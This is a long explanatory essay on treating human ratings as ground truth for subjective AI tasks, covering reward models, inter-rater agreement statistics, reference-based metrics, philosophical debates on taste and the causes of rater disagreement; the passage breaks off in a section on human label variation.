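# Human Ratings as Ground Truth for Subjective Tasks: Expert Judgement, Rater Disagreement and AI Substitutes

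## What does it mean to treat human ratings as ground truth?

In machine learning, ground truth is the set of answers that developers take to be correct when they test or train a model. Some tasks have a correct answer that a program can check. For example, 17 times 24 is 408. Other tasks, such as summarizing a news article, translating a text or writing a short story, have no single correct answer. Two good summaries may have hardly a sentence in common, and a reader who prefers the shorter one has not made a mistake. For such tasks, developers ask people to rate the outputs and then treat the ratings as ground truth.

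A rater, which papers also call an annotator, labeler or judge, is a person who scores an output or chooses between outputs. Expert raters, such as translators who rate translations, have professional training in the task. Lay raters have no such training, and many are crowd workers whom researchers hire online.

Developers use ratings to evaluate models and to train them. To find out whether a new model summarises better than the old one, for example, a laboratory shows raters the output of both. Ratings have more influence in training, where they determine what the model learns to do. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, and traditionally a programmer writes the rule that computes it. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain that this often fails because success is hard to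 define formally and a system that maximises a badly written rule tends to find the loopholes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback replaces the rule with people's judgements. The survey covers only methods in which human feedback is "the only source of truth about the objective".

Using the same people to train a model and to evaluate it can cause trouble. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early OpenAI study of tasks "defined only by human judgment", trained models on the choices of hired raters and then had the same workforce evaluate the results. It called this "perilous". High marks in such a test show that the model has learned to please these raters, but not that their judgements capture what anyone cares about.

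### Scores, comparisons and pooled labels

Raters can score each output, say from 1 to 5 for coherence, or make a pairwise comparison and pick the better of two outputs. Scores carry more information because they show how good each output is and how far apart two outputs are. But raters use scales differently, so one rater's 4 may be another's 3. Pairwise comparisons need no shared scale, but they don't show how much better the preferred output is or whether either output is good.

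Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when asked for an absolute number, while comparisons were almost as useful in artificial tests. They therefore had raters pick the best of four outputs, which also let them judge more options for each source text they read. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that raters work under instructions, time pressure and the assumptions of their culture, and that they may reward a confident answer that is wrong. This caution applies to both absolute scores and comparisons.

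When several people rate the same item, researchers usually combine their ratings into a pooled label, which is the mean, median or majority choice of the panel (the people who did the rating). Pooling is convenient, but it hides how much the raters disagreed. Suppose five raters give one story 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, and another story 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5. Both have a mean of 3.4, but most raters found the first story middling, while three loved the second and two disliked it. A model that learns only from the means cannot distinguish the two stories. The medians differ (3 and 5), but they don't show that two raters disliked the second story.

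### From choices to a reward model

People cannot rate every output that a model produces during training. For summarisation, Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 human choices, but training involved two million outputs. Developers therefore train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which outputs raters would prefer, and use it in place of the raters.

Most reward models rest on a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, each output has a hidden strength, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If one writes each strength as the exponential of a score r, which may be any number, the formula becomes:

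P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If summary A has a score of 2 and summary B has a score of 1, the difference is 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37 and 1/(1 + 0.37) is about 0.73, the model predicts that raters will choose A 73 per cent of the time. Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a difference of 3 gives 95 per cent.

To fit the reward model, developers show it comparisons that people have already made and penalise it by the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to each rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is about 0.31 if the rater chose A and about 1.31 if the rater chose B, to which the model gave only 27 per cent. Training adjusts the model to minimise the total penalty over all comparisons. Developers then train the main model to produce outputs with high predicted reward. Ziegler and colleagues added a penalty for drifting far from the original model,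 partly because the reward model's predictions are reliable only for outputs similar to those it was trained on.

Only differences between scores matter in this scheme. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73 per cent as 2 and 1, so a score of 2 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore calls a reward model a proxy and "not an absolute measurement device". The scores also don't show why the raters split. The formula gives the same gap whether everyone leans mildly towards A, or 73 per cent firmly want A and 27 per cent just as firmly want B.

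An AI rater is a language model prompted or trained to give the ratings a person would otherwise give. Papers often call it an LLM (large language model) judge. For example, Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, gave a model an article, a summary and a criterion, asked for one digit from 1 to 5, and averaged the five possible digits, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it.

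### Measuring agreement

If ratings are to serve as an answer key, it matters whether different raters agree. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. It overstates reliability because some agreement happens by chance. Two raters who chose between two labels by tossing coins would agree on half the items on average. Chance agreement also depends on how common each answer is. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, discuss a case in which 95 per cent of items fall into one category. Two raters who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on 90.5 per cent of items (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05), so an observed agreement of 90 per cent, though high, would be slightly worse than chance.

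Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa's numerator is the raters' agreement beyond chance, and its denominator is the most they could have achieved beyond chance. Suppose two raters compare 100 pairs of summaries, each picks the first summary about half the time, and they agree on 73 pairs. Chance agreement is 0.50, so kappa is (0.73 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.46, meaning they achieved a little under half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

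Real ratings can look much like this. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), pairs of raters agreed on 72.1 per cent of their picks, and a version of kappa for larger panels was 0.421. The same raters also answered yes-or-no questions, including one to which they said yes only 11.8 per cent of the time. On that question, kappa was 0.411, while Gwet's AC1, a coefficient less sensitive to rare answers, was 0.846. The raters therefore look much more consistent by AC1 than by kappa.

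Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. The communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff developed it for content analysis, in which researchers sort texts into categories, and Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For the 100 pairs above, alpha is 1 − 0.27/0.50 = 0.46, the same as kappa apart from a small adjustment for sample size. Alpha is more useful where kappa is awkward to apply, because it accepts any number of raters, works with missing ratings and can count small disagreements less than large ones. If the researcher measures disagreement by squared differences, a 4 against a 5 counts as 1, while a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. Both coefficients are 1 when raters agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as much as expected by chance, and negative when they agree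 less than that.

Krippendorff's conventional minimum for alpha is 0.667. According to the summary of his textbook in *K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024), 0.80 and above is satisfactory, 0.67 to 0.79 supports tentative conclusions, and anything lower is poor. Artstein and Poesio trace the 0.667 minimum to a 1980 passage that was "highly tentative and cautious", and they note that Krippendorff later called even 0.80 "a pretty low standard". Many medical researchers use a more lenient scale, on which the example's 0.46 counts as "moderate" agreement. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, object that all such boundaries are arbitrary and lack a theoretical foundation.

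The convention works especially badly for open-ended tasks. *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (Braylan, Alonso and Lease, 2022) examines a set of human translations with an alpha of just 0.35, even though different people's translations of the same sentence were plainly closer to each other than to translations of other sentences. An alpha below 0.667 is a good reason to inspect the data, but it is not enough to decide whether they are usable.

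### Reliability and the ceiling it sets

Agreement is evidence of reliability, which is how consistently the same rater or similar raters reproduce a rating. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, distinguishes stability (one person repeats the work and gets the same result), replicability (independent people following the same instructions get the same result) and accuracy (the result matches a trusted standard). Accuracy would be the strongest evidence, but he observes that a trusted standard is rarely available. Developers collected ratings of summaries and stories because they had no such standard, so they can't check the ratings for accuracy and must settle for replicability.

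One rater alone is often unreliable, and averaging several helps. Each score has a part that raters of this kind would on average give the item, and a part peculiar to this rater on this occasion. The shared part survives averaging. The peculiar parts, if they are independent, tend to cancel. Let R1 be the reliability of a single rater, which researchers can estimate from the correlation between two individual raters' scores (1 if the two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, 0 if they are unrelated). The Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910, predicts the reliability of the mean of k such raters:

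R_k = k × R1 / (1 + (k − 1) × R1)

With R1 = 0.5 and five raters, this gives 2.5/3, or 0.83. Ten raters give 0.91 and twenty give 0.95, so each extra rater adds less than the one before.

A panel's reliability also limits how closely anything else can match it. When R1 is 0.5, the shared and peculiar parts of the scores vary equally, so we can set each variance to 1. Averaging over five raters shrinks the peculiar variance to 0.2. The panel's means then have a variance of 1.2, of which 1 is shared, and 1/1.2 is the 0.83 just computed. A perfect predictor would return the shared part for every item. Cumlin (2026) proves in *Rho-Perfect* that its correlation with the panel's mean equals the square root of that ratio, here about 0.91. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) separately derives the same expression. No other measure, human or machine, can be expected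 to correlate above 0.91 with this panel's mean, because the rest of the variation is chance in the panel's own ratings.

Cumlin checked the result by splitting panels in two. In theory, the square of the ceiling equals the correlation between two similar panels. On 4,974 speech clips with eight quality ratings each, the formula predicted a correlation of 0.798, and the actual correlation between the two halves was 0.801. The fit was looser on a noisier speech collection, with 0.258 predicted and 0.297 found. The ceiling assumes that errors are independent. An AI rater trained on these same ratings could reproduce some of the panel's random errors and so exceed the ceiling.

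An AI rater that correlates at 0.80 with the five-person panel looks mediocre compared with a perfect correlation of 1, but rather good compared with the ceiling of 0.91. One panel member would be expected to correlate at only about 0.63 with the mean of the other four, a comparison known as the held-out human baseline.

### Reliability without validity

These statistics measure whether ratings are consistent, but not whether they are valid, meaning that they measure the quality they are meant to measure. If a researcher told raters always to prefer the longer of two summaries, kappa would approach 1, but the ratings would measure length. The same problem can arise without such a crude instruction, since, as Artstein and Poesio point out, two observers of an event may share a prejudice and both be wrong. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, adds that oversimplified guidelines can raise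 agreement, while low agreement may reflect an item that can truly be read in more than one way.

Narayanan found a stark case in SummEval, a public collection of 1,600 summaries that 16 systems wrote of 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowd workers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including coherence. For coherence, the crowd's reliability is 0.49 for one rater and 0.83 for the five-person mean, and the ceiling is 0.91, all very close to the worked example above. These data are sound by the usual standards, but the crowd's mean scores are almost uncorrelated with the experts' (0.006 to 0.072 across the four qualities). The crowd's scores varied with the article, but differences between systems explained no more of the variation than chance would. A researcher who used these scores to rank the 16 systems would get an almost uninformative ranking, and could not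 detect the problem from the reliability figures.

The data show that the two panels are not interchangeable but, as Narayanan acknowledges, they don't prove the experts right. The experts' agreement also partly reflects the rating procedure. They rated in two rounds, and their alpha rose from 0.41 in the first to 0.71 in the second, when they could see one another's first scores. Some of that rise may come from experts correcting their mistakes. But Krippendorff warns that agreement is deceptively high when raters confer or settle doubts by consensus, because it no longer shows how well independent raters would agree.

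More raters of the same kind would have pushed the crowd panel's reliability, and its ceiling, closer to 1 without exposing the problem with the panel. Narayanan proposes an easy check, separate from the reliability calculation, of how much of the variation in the ratings comes from what is being compared, in this case the systems. If that share is too small, the ratings cannot rank the systems, and even if it is large enough, they may rank them by the wrong quality.

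## Why can enjoyment, translations and summaries not be scored objectively?

It is hard to tell whether ratings measure the right quality when how good an output is depends partly on things outside it. *It's the End of the Gold Standard as we Know it* (Basile, 2020) calls a task objective if people's judgements depend only on the thing they are judging, and subjective if the judges' own characteristics inevitably influence them. Most tasks fall between these extremes. Labelling the nouns and verbs in a sentence is close to objective, while deciding whether a remark is offensive is highly subjective. Judging enjoyment, summaries and translations is partly subjective, but for different reasons.

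An enjoyment rating reports how a reader responded to a story. If she laughed all the way through, a flaw in the plot can't prove that she didn't enjoy it. Researchers can measure her enjoyment, for instance by asking her, but no story is enjoyable to a fixed degree independent of its readers. If her brother was bored by the same story, both ratings can be accurate.

The quality of a summary depends on what the reader needs it for. Suppose a newspaper covers a trial of a new heart drug. A doctor who may prescribe the drug needs the dose, the number of patients and the side effects. A commuter wants to know in a sentence or two whether the drug worked. A summary that suits the doctor is too long for the commuter, and nothing in the article determines which reader the summary should be written for.

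In translation, many errors are matters of fact. If a translator turns 12 March into 21 March, the translation is wrong, whoever reads it. But no fact about either language determines how many clumsy sentences are as bad as one wrong date. A wrong date in a contract may matter more than any amount of clumsy phrasing, but readers of a novel may never notice it, while clumsy prose could ruin the book.

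### Comparison with a reference text

Developers have long tried to avoid these difficulties by having a person write a good answer, called a reference, and a program count how many of its words appear in the model's output. But a good output can use different words from the reference.

Scoring a translation by its overlap with a reference, meaning the share of its words that also appear there, can rank a mistranslation above a good translation. Suppose the reference for the German sentence "Er kam zu spät, weil sein Zug ausgefallen war" is "He was late because his train had been cancelled." Another good translation is "They cancelled his train, so he didn't get there on time." Ignoring capitals, only four of its eleven words (cancelled, his, train, he) appear in the reference, so its overlap is 36 per cent. The mistranslation "He was late because his train had been delayed" shares eight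 of its nine words with the reference, so its overlap is 89 per cent, although it is wrong about what happened to the train.

BLEU, the most common overlap measure for translation, makes the contrast starker. It calculates what proportion of the output's runs of one, two, three and four words also appear in the reference, takes the geometric average of the four proportions, and penalises outputs that are too short. For the mistranslation, the proportions are 8/9, 7/8, 6/7 and 5/6, which give a score of 0.86 out of 1. The good translation shares no run of three words with the reference, so its score is 0. Developers usually add up the matches over a whole test set, so one such sentence doesn't reduce the overall score to zero, but it contributes very little.

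ROUGE, a family of measures widely used for summaries, often works in the other direction, counting how much of the reference appears in the output. When it counts single words, the good translation scores 4/9 and the mistranslation 8/9. Unlike good translations, good summaries can differ in content as well as wording. If the reference is the doctor's summary, even a program that compared meanings perfectly would give the commuter's summary a lower score for leaving out the dose.

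*Quality expectations of machine translation* (2018) notes that BLEU does not account for errors in meaning, and that people may prefer the translation with the lower score. Newer measures accept synonyms or compare numerical representations of words in context, so they can give some credit for "didn't get there on time" in place of "was late". They still depend on a reference translation.

Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, tested how much the reference matters. They took 22 systems from a 2019 English–German translation competition and had linguists reword the reference translations as much as possible without changing the meaning. The correlation between BLEU's ranking of the systems and the human ranking rose from 0.88 with the original references to 0.91 with the reworded ones, and newer measures also agreed better with the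 human ranking. The likely reason is that human translators tend to follow the word order of the source, so scoring against an ordinary reference favours systems that do the same. Adding more references didn't solve the problem, since all four sets together gave a correlation of 0.90.

The correlation of 0.88 comes from a competition that included both strong and weak systems, which are easy to tell apart, and in two successive years BLEU and human raters had picked different winners. Overlap is therefore more useful for spotting a bad system than for choosing between two good ones. It also does not remove the need for human ratings, since Freitag and colleagues had to use them to find out whether BLEU was working. Those ratings may have had a similar bias. Raters scored the reworded references as slightly less accurate than the originals (81.8 against 85.3 out of 100), and the researchers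 suspect this may be because a translation is easier to check when it follows the order of the source.

A reference text is hardly any use for scoring fiction. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) point out in *LitBench* that a single prompt can lead to countless valid stories.

### Agreement on the parts and disagreement on the whole

Another approach is to have people rate accuracy, fluency and brevity separately, hoping they will agree more about each component than about overall quality. But even if the doctor and the commuter gave two summaries of the drug trial identical scores out of 10 for every component, they could still disagree about which summary is better, because they weigh the components differently.

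| | Accuracy | Fluency | Brevity | Doctor's total | Commuter's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 9 | 6 | 5 | **8.0** | 6.9 |
| Summary B | 7 | 8 | 9 | 7.4 | **7.9** |
| Doctor's weights | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | | |
| Commuter's weights | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | | |

The doctor's total for summary A is 0.7 × 9 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.1 × 5 = 8.0. The doctor prefers A and the commuter prefers B, although they agree about everything either of them observed. Better instructions on how to score fluency would not resolve their disagreement. With these scores, anyone who gives accuracy less than half the total weight will prefer B.

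The weights matter only because each summary is better than the other in some way. If A were more accurate, more fluent and shorter, everyone who valued those three things would choose it. So raters can often agree that an output is terrible and still disagree about which of two decent ones is better. Developers comparing two strong models often face this disagreement.

### Can a judgement of taste be mistaken?

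If the doctor and the commuter are both entitled to their weights, neither is wrong. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the same is true of judgements about art, and their answers imply collecting ratings from different people.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argues in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) that some people are better judges of art than others. He grants that the proverb that there is no disputing about tastes seems sensible, but notes that nobody takes it seriously when someone ranks John Ogilby, a minor poet, with Milton. For Hume, good critics have sound sense, a delicate taste, practice, wide experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. Where such critics agree, their joint verdict is the standard of taste.

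Hume borrows a story from *Don Quixote* to explain delicacy of taste. Two men taste wine from a cask, and one says it is good apart from a hint of leather, the other apart from a hint of iron. The others laugh at both men until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. The two men had detected something real that the others had missed.

A developer who followed Hume would hire several qualified critics rather than a large crowd. The critics would read each story more than once, since Hume distrusts first impressions, and judge it from the position of its intended audience. On this view, a doctor could rate summaries for commuters if the developer explained who they were for. Finding the right critics is harder, because a short story rarely contains anything that could prove a critic right. Hume's best test of taste is to appeal to works that many nations and ages have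 admired. No new story has such a record, but a developer could test critics on older works first.

Hume accepts that good critics can disagree. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. One reader is very sensitive to blemishes, while another "pardons twenty absurdities and defects for one elevated or pathetic stroke". Hume thinks no standard can decide between these two readers, who differ in much the same way as the doctor and the commuter.

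Max Kölbel's *Faultless Disagreement* (2004) defines this kind of case as one where one person believes a claim, another believes its opposite, and neither has made a mistake. For example, Olivia thinks that Matisse is a better painter than Picasso and Felicity thinks that he isn't, though both know the work of both painters well. There is a short argument that this is impossible. If Matisse is better, Felicity believes something untrue, and if he isn't, Olivia does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them is mistaken.

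Kölbel responds by changing the last premise, so that a mistake means believing something that is untrue from one's own perspective. Perspectives can differ on whether sardines are tasty, but not on how many chairs are in a room, so a disagreement about the chairs shows that somebody has miscounted. On this view, people can still be mistaken about taste. Someone who has forgotten what an actress looked like can be wrong about whether she was prettier than another, and presumably a rater who skimmed a story can be wrong about whether it was good.

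Kölbel rejects the view that "Matisse is better" just means "I prefer Matisse". Someone who believed on Monday that Matisse was better might look at more paintings and decide that this belief was false, even though it is still true that they preferred him on Monday. The wording of a rating task therefore matters, because a thoughtful rater may answer "Which story did you prefer?" and "Which story is better?" differently.

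If faultless disagreement is common, a majority vote doesn't show that the minority was wrong, and developers should collect ratings from the people who will use the outputs. Basile similarly argues that in highly subjective tasks every sincere opinion should count, and that researchers should publish each individual rating and test models against those ratings instead of a single pooled label.

Realists about taste reply that one side is wrong. Simion and Kelp, in *Aesthetic Disagreement, Aesthetic Testimony, and Defeat*, describe Mary, who buys a felt hat decorated with velvet aubergines and thinks it gorgeous. If one friend with traditional tastes calls it ugly, Mary need not change her mind. But if all her avant-garde friends find it hideous, or fashion experts unanimously vote it the ugliest hat of the year, she should become less confident. This is easy to explain if there is a fact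 about whether the hat is pretty, because other people's verdicts are evidence of that fact. It is less clear why she should care about their verdicts if the truth depends only on her perspective.

A relativist could answer that Mary's friends share her taste, so their reaction helps her predict what she will think once the novelty wears off. Simion and Kelp reply that the experts' verdict should worry her even if she doesn't know whether they share her taste. I'm not convinced this is decisive for ratings of stories, since people could reasonably doubt whether experts with very different tastes should influence her at all.

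On the realist view, ratings are imperfect measurements of a single fact, so developers should collect many of them, give more weight to reliable raters, and treat disagreement as a sign that at least one rater is wrong.

Realists still have to explain why disputes about taste feel different from disputes about facts. Simion and Kelp suggest that the person who is wrong may be blameless because they formed their belief in a sensible way. But Baker (2014) objects to this kind of explanation in *The Limits of Faultless Disagreement*. People can also be blamelessly wrong about the price of milk, so blamelessness doesn't explain what is special about taste. Most people don't seem to be realists anyway. According to *Further exploration of anti-realist intuitions about aesthetic judgment* (2021), earlier studies found that ordinary people almost universally reject the idea that there is a single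 fact of the matter in aesthetic disputes. They could be mistaken, but we shouldn't assume that lay raters who call a story "better" mean more than that they liked it.

Baker also challenges relativists with extreme cases. It may be faultless to prefer Mozart to Beethoven, but it seems obtuse to insist that "Three Blind Mice" is a better piece of music than Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, however sincerely one prefers it. Baker therefore develops a position between the two camps, based on Hume. On this view, an aesthetic claim is true if ideal critics converge on it, false if they converge on its opposite, and neither if they diverge.

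This position is the most useful one for ratings of literary quality because it gives developers a reason to treat unanimous and divided panels differently. A pooled label is a reasonable answer key when qualified critics agree, but if they remain divided after careful reading, there may be no right answer. Real critics are not ideal, though, and some of their disagreements will come from haste or prejudice.

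### Would a detailed checklist remove the subjectivity?

One possible objection is that the questions are just too vague. Instead of asking whether a summary is good, a developer could ask whether it gives the correct dose, mentions the side effects and is under 60 words. Different people can check such items and get the same answers, and when they don't, the developer can see where they differ. MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics) is a detailed checklist of this kind for translation, in which raters mark, classify and weigh each error.

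But someone has to decide how much each item counts, and giving every item one point is also a decision. Suppose a checklist has four items on accuracy, one on fluency and one on brevity, and each item is scored using the table above, so that all four accuracy items get the summary's accuracy score. Accuracy then has two thirds of the weight, and summary A wins by 7.8 to 7.5. If the designer merges the four accuracy items into one, each component has a third of the weight, and B wins by 8.0 to 6.7. This reverses the ranking, perhaps without the designer noticing, even though the judgements about both summaries are unchanged.

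Someone also has to choose the items on a checklist, and the easiest ones to check may not be the ones that matter. Fein and colleagues studied pairs of stories from a Reddit writing forum, where readers had given one story clearly more votes than the other. In the 50 pairs they read closely, the losing stories were not generally ungrammatical or incoherent. Many felt dry, while the winners often had a surprising twist or a good joke. Fifty pairs from one forum is a small sample, but a checklist of grammar and coherence would evidently have missed much of what these readers cared about.

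Adding "has a twist" to the checklist would not help much. One prompt called for a very short story with a twist ending. In the winning story, a singer who bows to thunderous applause turns out to be washing her hair. In the losing one, a final battle between God and Satan turns out to have taken place in an asylum. Both have a twist, so both would get the point. To separate them, the checklist would need an item such as "has a good twist", and scoring that item would require the judgement the checklist was supposed to replace. Hume noticed the same difficulty with critics, who all praise elegance and simplicity but mean different things by them.

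When readers disagree with the checklist about a story, a developer who wants to know what readers enjoy should revise the checklist. Hume argues the same for the rules of art, which he regards as generalisations about what has pleased people. The Italian poet Ariosto wrote improbable and incoherent tales that delighted readers. Hume attributes the delight to the poems' other virtues, but he adds that if the supposed faults themselves please, "they cannot be faults", and the critic should revise the rule.

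A checklist works best when someone has the authority to decide what a text is for. A hospital that orders summaries for its doctors can decide that a summary with a wrong dose fails and that style hardly matters. Its staff can then apply the checklist consistently, and developers can use it as a reward when training a model. The scores measure how well a summary meets the hospital's requirements, so a commuter who wants a summary for another purpose has no reason to adopt them.

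## How much do human raters disagree, and is the disagreement error?

Some of the earliest raters of language models disagreed more often than they agreed. Ziegler and colleagues asked hired raters to pick the most cheerful of four continuations of a book passage, or the best of four summaries of a Reddit post. When the researchers made some of the same choices, a researcher and a hired rater picked the same continuation 44 per cent of the time and the same summary 38 per cent of the time. (The paper's main text gives 38 and 46 per cent, but its appendix attributes those figures to pairs of hired raters.) Two people choosing at random would agree 25 per cent of the time.

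Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed raters only two summaries at a time, which raises chance agreement to 50 per cent. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, had about 40 contractors rank four to nine outputs per prompt, and each ranking yields a set of pairwise choices. The table gives the raw agreement in these projects. The figures in brackets show the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that raters achieved, assuming a random rater picks every option equally often.

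| | Options | Two hired raters | Hired rater and researcher | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, continuations | 4 | 38% (0.17) | 44% (0.25) | 62% (0.49) |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | 4 | 46% (0.28) | 38% (0.17) | 61% (0.48) |
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | 2 | 72% (0.44) | 77% (0.54) | 73% (0.46) |
| InstructGPT, mixed tasks | 2 | 73% (0.45) | – | – |

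Agreement also depends on how much the outputs differ. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project, agreement ranged from about 65 per cent, when the least proficient raters compared two summaries from the same model, to about 85 per cent, when the most proficient raters compared a weak model's summary with one written by a person.

More recent figures are similar, but they depend heavily on how researchers treat ties. In *TaP* (2025), agreement between people was nearly 80 per cent on 300 samples. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people who compared research ideas gave the same answer only 44 per cent of the time, but they picked opposite winners only 10 per cent of the time. In the other 46 per cent, one called a tie and the other chose a winner. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) offered no "equally good" option, so that raters would look closely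 at small differences. Without that option, two people who both see almost no difference may pick opposite winners.

### Four causes of disagreement

Two raters may disagree because one was careless, the instructions left something unspecified, the item has more than one reading, or the raters want different things. A single pair of conflicting ratings looks the same in all four cases, so researchers need further evidence to identify the cause.

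| Cause | Example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | A rater skims both summaries and guesses | The rater fails easy test items |
| Unclear instructions | Nobody has said whether a summary may copy whole sentences | Raters converge once they learn the rule |
| Ambiguous item | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" could ask for a self-description or a working command prompt | Raters converge once the user explains the request |
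| Taste or values | One rater wants detail and another wants brevity | Each rater makes the same kind of choice again, on this item and on others |

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people rate how similar two texts were. When the texts were identical, 46 of 48 ratings were the maximum, so the raters were evidently paying attention. They also rated some ordinary pairs twice, with a long delay in between and the texts in reverse order, and gave the same overall similarity rating in only 16 of 24 cases. Carelessness probably doesn't explain much of this inconsistency, since even an attentive person can hesitate between a 3 and a 4.

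Preferences can be just as unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT, where one answer drew on personal information about them. Ten of them judged 75 pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer 68 per cent of the time. The rate was 74 per cent when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59 per cent when they had called it "slightly better". Because the raters were the users and were compared with their own earlier judgements, the changes can't be explained by raters guessing what someone else wanted or by differences in taste between people.

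Suppose each choice matches a person's settled preference with probability 0.8, independently each time. The person then repeats a choice with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, the observed rate. But two people with identical preferences would also agree 68 per cent of the time, so the 73 per cent agreement among InstructGPT's raters doesn't prove that their tastes differ. The comparison is rough, because the tasks were different, ten people is a small sample, and some of them may have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other answer. To show that tastes differ, researchers would have to show that people agree with themselves more than with one another on the same items.

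In Stiennon and colleagues' project, researchers agreed with one another on 65 to 80 per cent of comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on about 95 per cent of those they had discussed. Presumably one of them had often missed something, or they had been applying different criteria and could settle on one. But colleagues may also defer to each other, and these shared a goal that ordinary readers don't have. Two readers who prefer summaries of different lengths could still disagree after a long discussion.

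Adding raters reduces the effect of random mistakes. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority choice of three hired raters, agreement with the researchers rose from 72 to 77 per cent. But a majority vote also overrides raters who have different tastes, so we can't tell from the improvement whether it removed mistakes or minority tastes.

If researchers know who gave each rating, they can test whether a model trained on some raters predicts the choices of others. The InstructGPT team divided its raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4 per cent of the choices made by raters in the training groups and 69.6 per cent of those made by raters in the new group. The groups of contractors therefore differed little, but this is weak evidence about the wider public, and groups can have similar averages even when the individuals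 in them differ.

### Can better instructions remove the disagreement?

The table above offers some support for the idea that most disagreement comes from careless or badly supervised work. After the disappointing results of 2019, OpenAI gave its raters detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room, commented on their work and dismissed the weakest. For summaries, agreement between hired raters and researchers rose from 0.17 to 0.54, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the earlier raters had apparently checked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy, and nobody had told them to penalise copying.

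Agreement between two researchers hardly changed, though, at 0.48 in the first project and 0.46 in the second. The projects differed in several ways, so this is not a controlled comparison. But better supervision seems to have brought the raters up to the researchers' level without reducing disagreement among people who understood the task and were trying hard.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, also report a large improvement in agreement. About 1,000 people scored chatbot answers for this NVIDIA dataset, and kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 in the initial ratings to 0.791 in the final ones. The team clarified its guidelines, for example on how to judge helpfulness when a request is unclear, but it also filtered the ratings. It collected up to five ratings per answer and kept only the three that agreed most, removed raters who often disagreed with others, and dropped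 about a tenth of the samples because their remaining ratings were still too far apart. Altogether, the team and its contractor threw out about half of all ratings, so it is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from the guidelines.

Filtering can greatly increase measured agreement without any new ratings. In the companion dataset HelpSteer2-Preference, raters compared two answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Kappa was 0.489 for the raw ratings. It rose to 0.843 after Wang, Bukharin and colleagues kept only the three most similar ratings for each pair and dropped the tenth of pairs on which even those three were far apart. It reached 0.878 when they also dropped pairs whose average rounded to zero.

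Suppose five raters give a pair −3, −3, 2, 2 and 3. The procedure keeps the three most similar ratings, 2, 2 and 3, and discards the two from people who found the first answer much better. The published label therefore favours the second answer, with close agreement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the same procedure on a larger dataset and reports a kappa of 0.890, but this covers only the ratings that were kept. Two raters picked at random would agree much less. The paper explains that wide disagreement suggests a task was too subjective or that raters missed something important, but the filter removes both kinds of case without distinguishing them.

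Filtering also does not always improve a model trained on the ratings. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out raters with low agreement did not improve their reward model, and that even low-confidence choices were worth keeping.

Asking raters a different question may be a better way to reduce disagreement. Ziegler and colleagues point out that choosing the best of several flawed summaries requires a rater to weigh one flaw against another. They suggest asking the rater to describe a problem with a summary or correct it instead. Two raters may disagree about which problem is worst but still agree that each has found a real one.

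### Disagreement as information

Barbara Plank, a computational linguist, argued in 2022 that researchers should stop treating all differences between raters as noise. Her term "human label variation" covers genuine disagreement, subjectivity and items with several plausible answers. Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski found in 2019 that raters differ even on a task that seems like logic, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, raters might have to decide whether it follows that a man holding a guitar is a musician. The disagreements often persisted when Pavlick and Kwiatkowski collected more ratings or gave raters more context.

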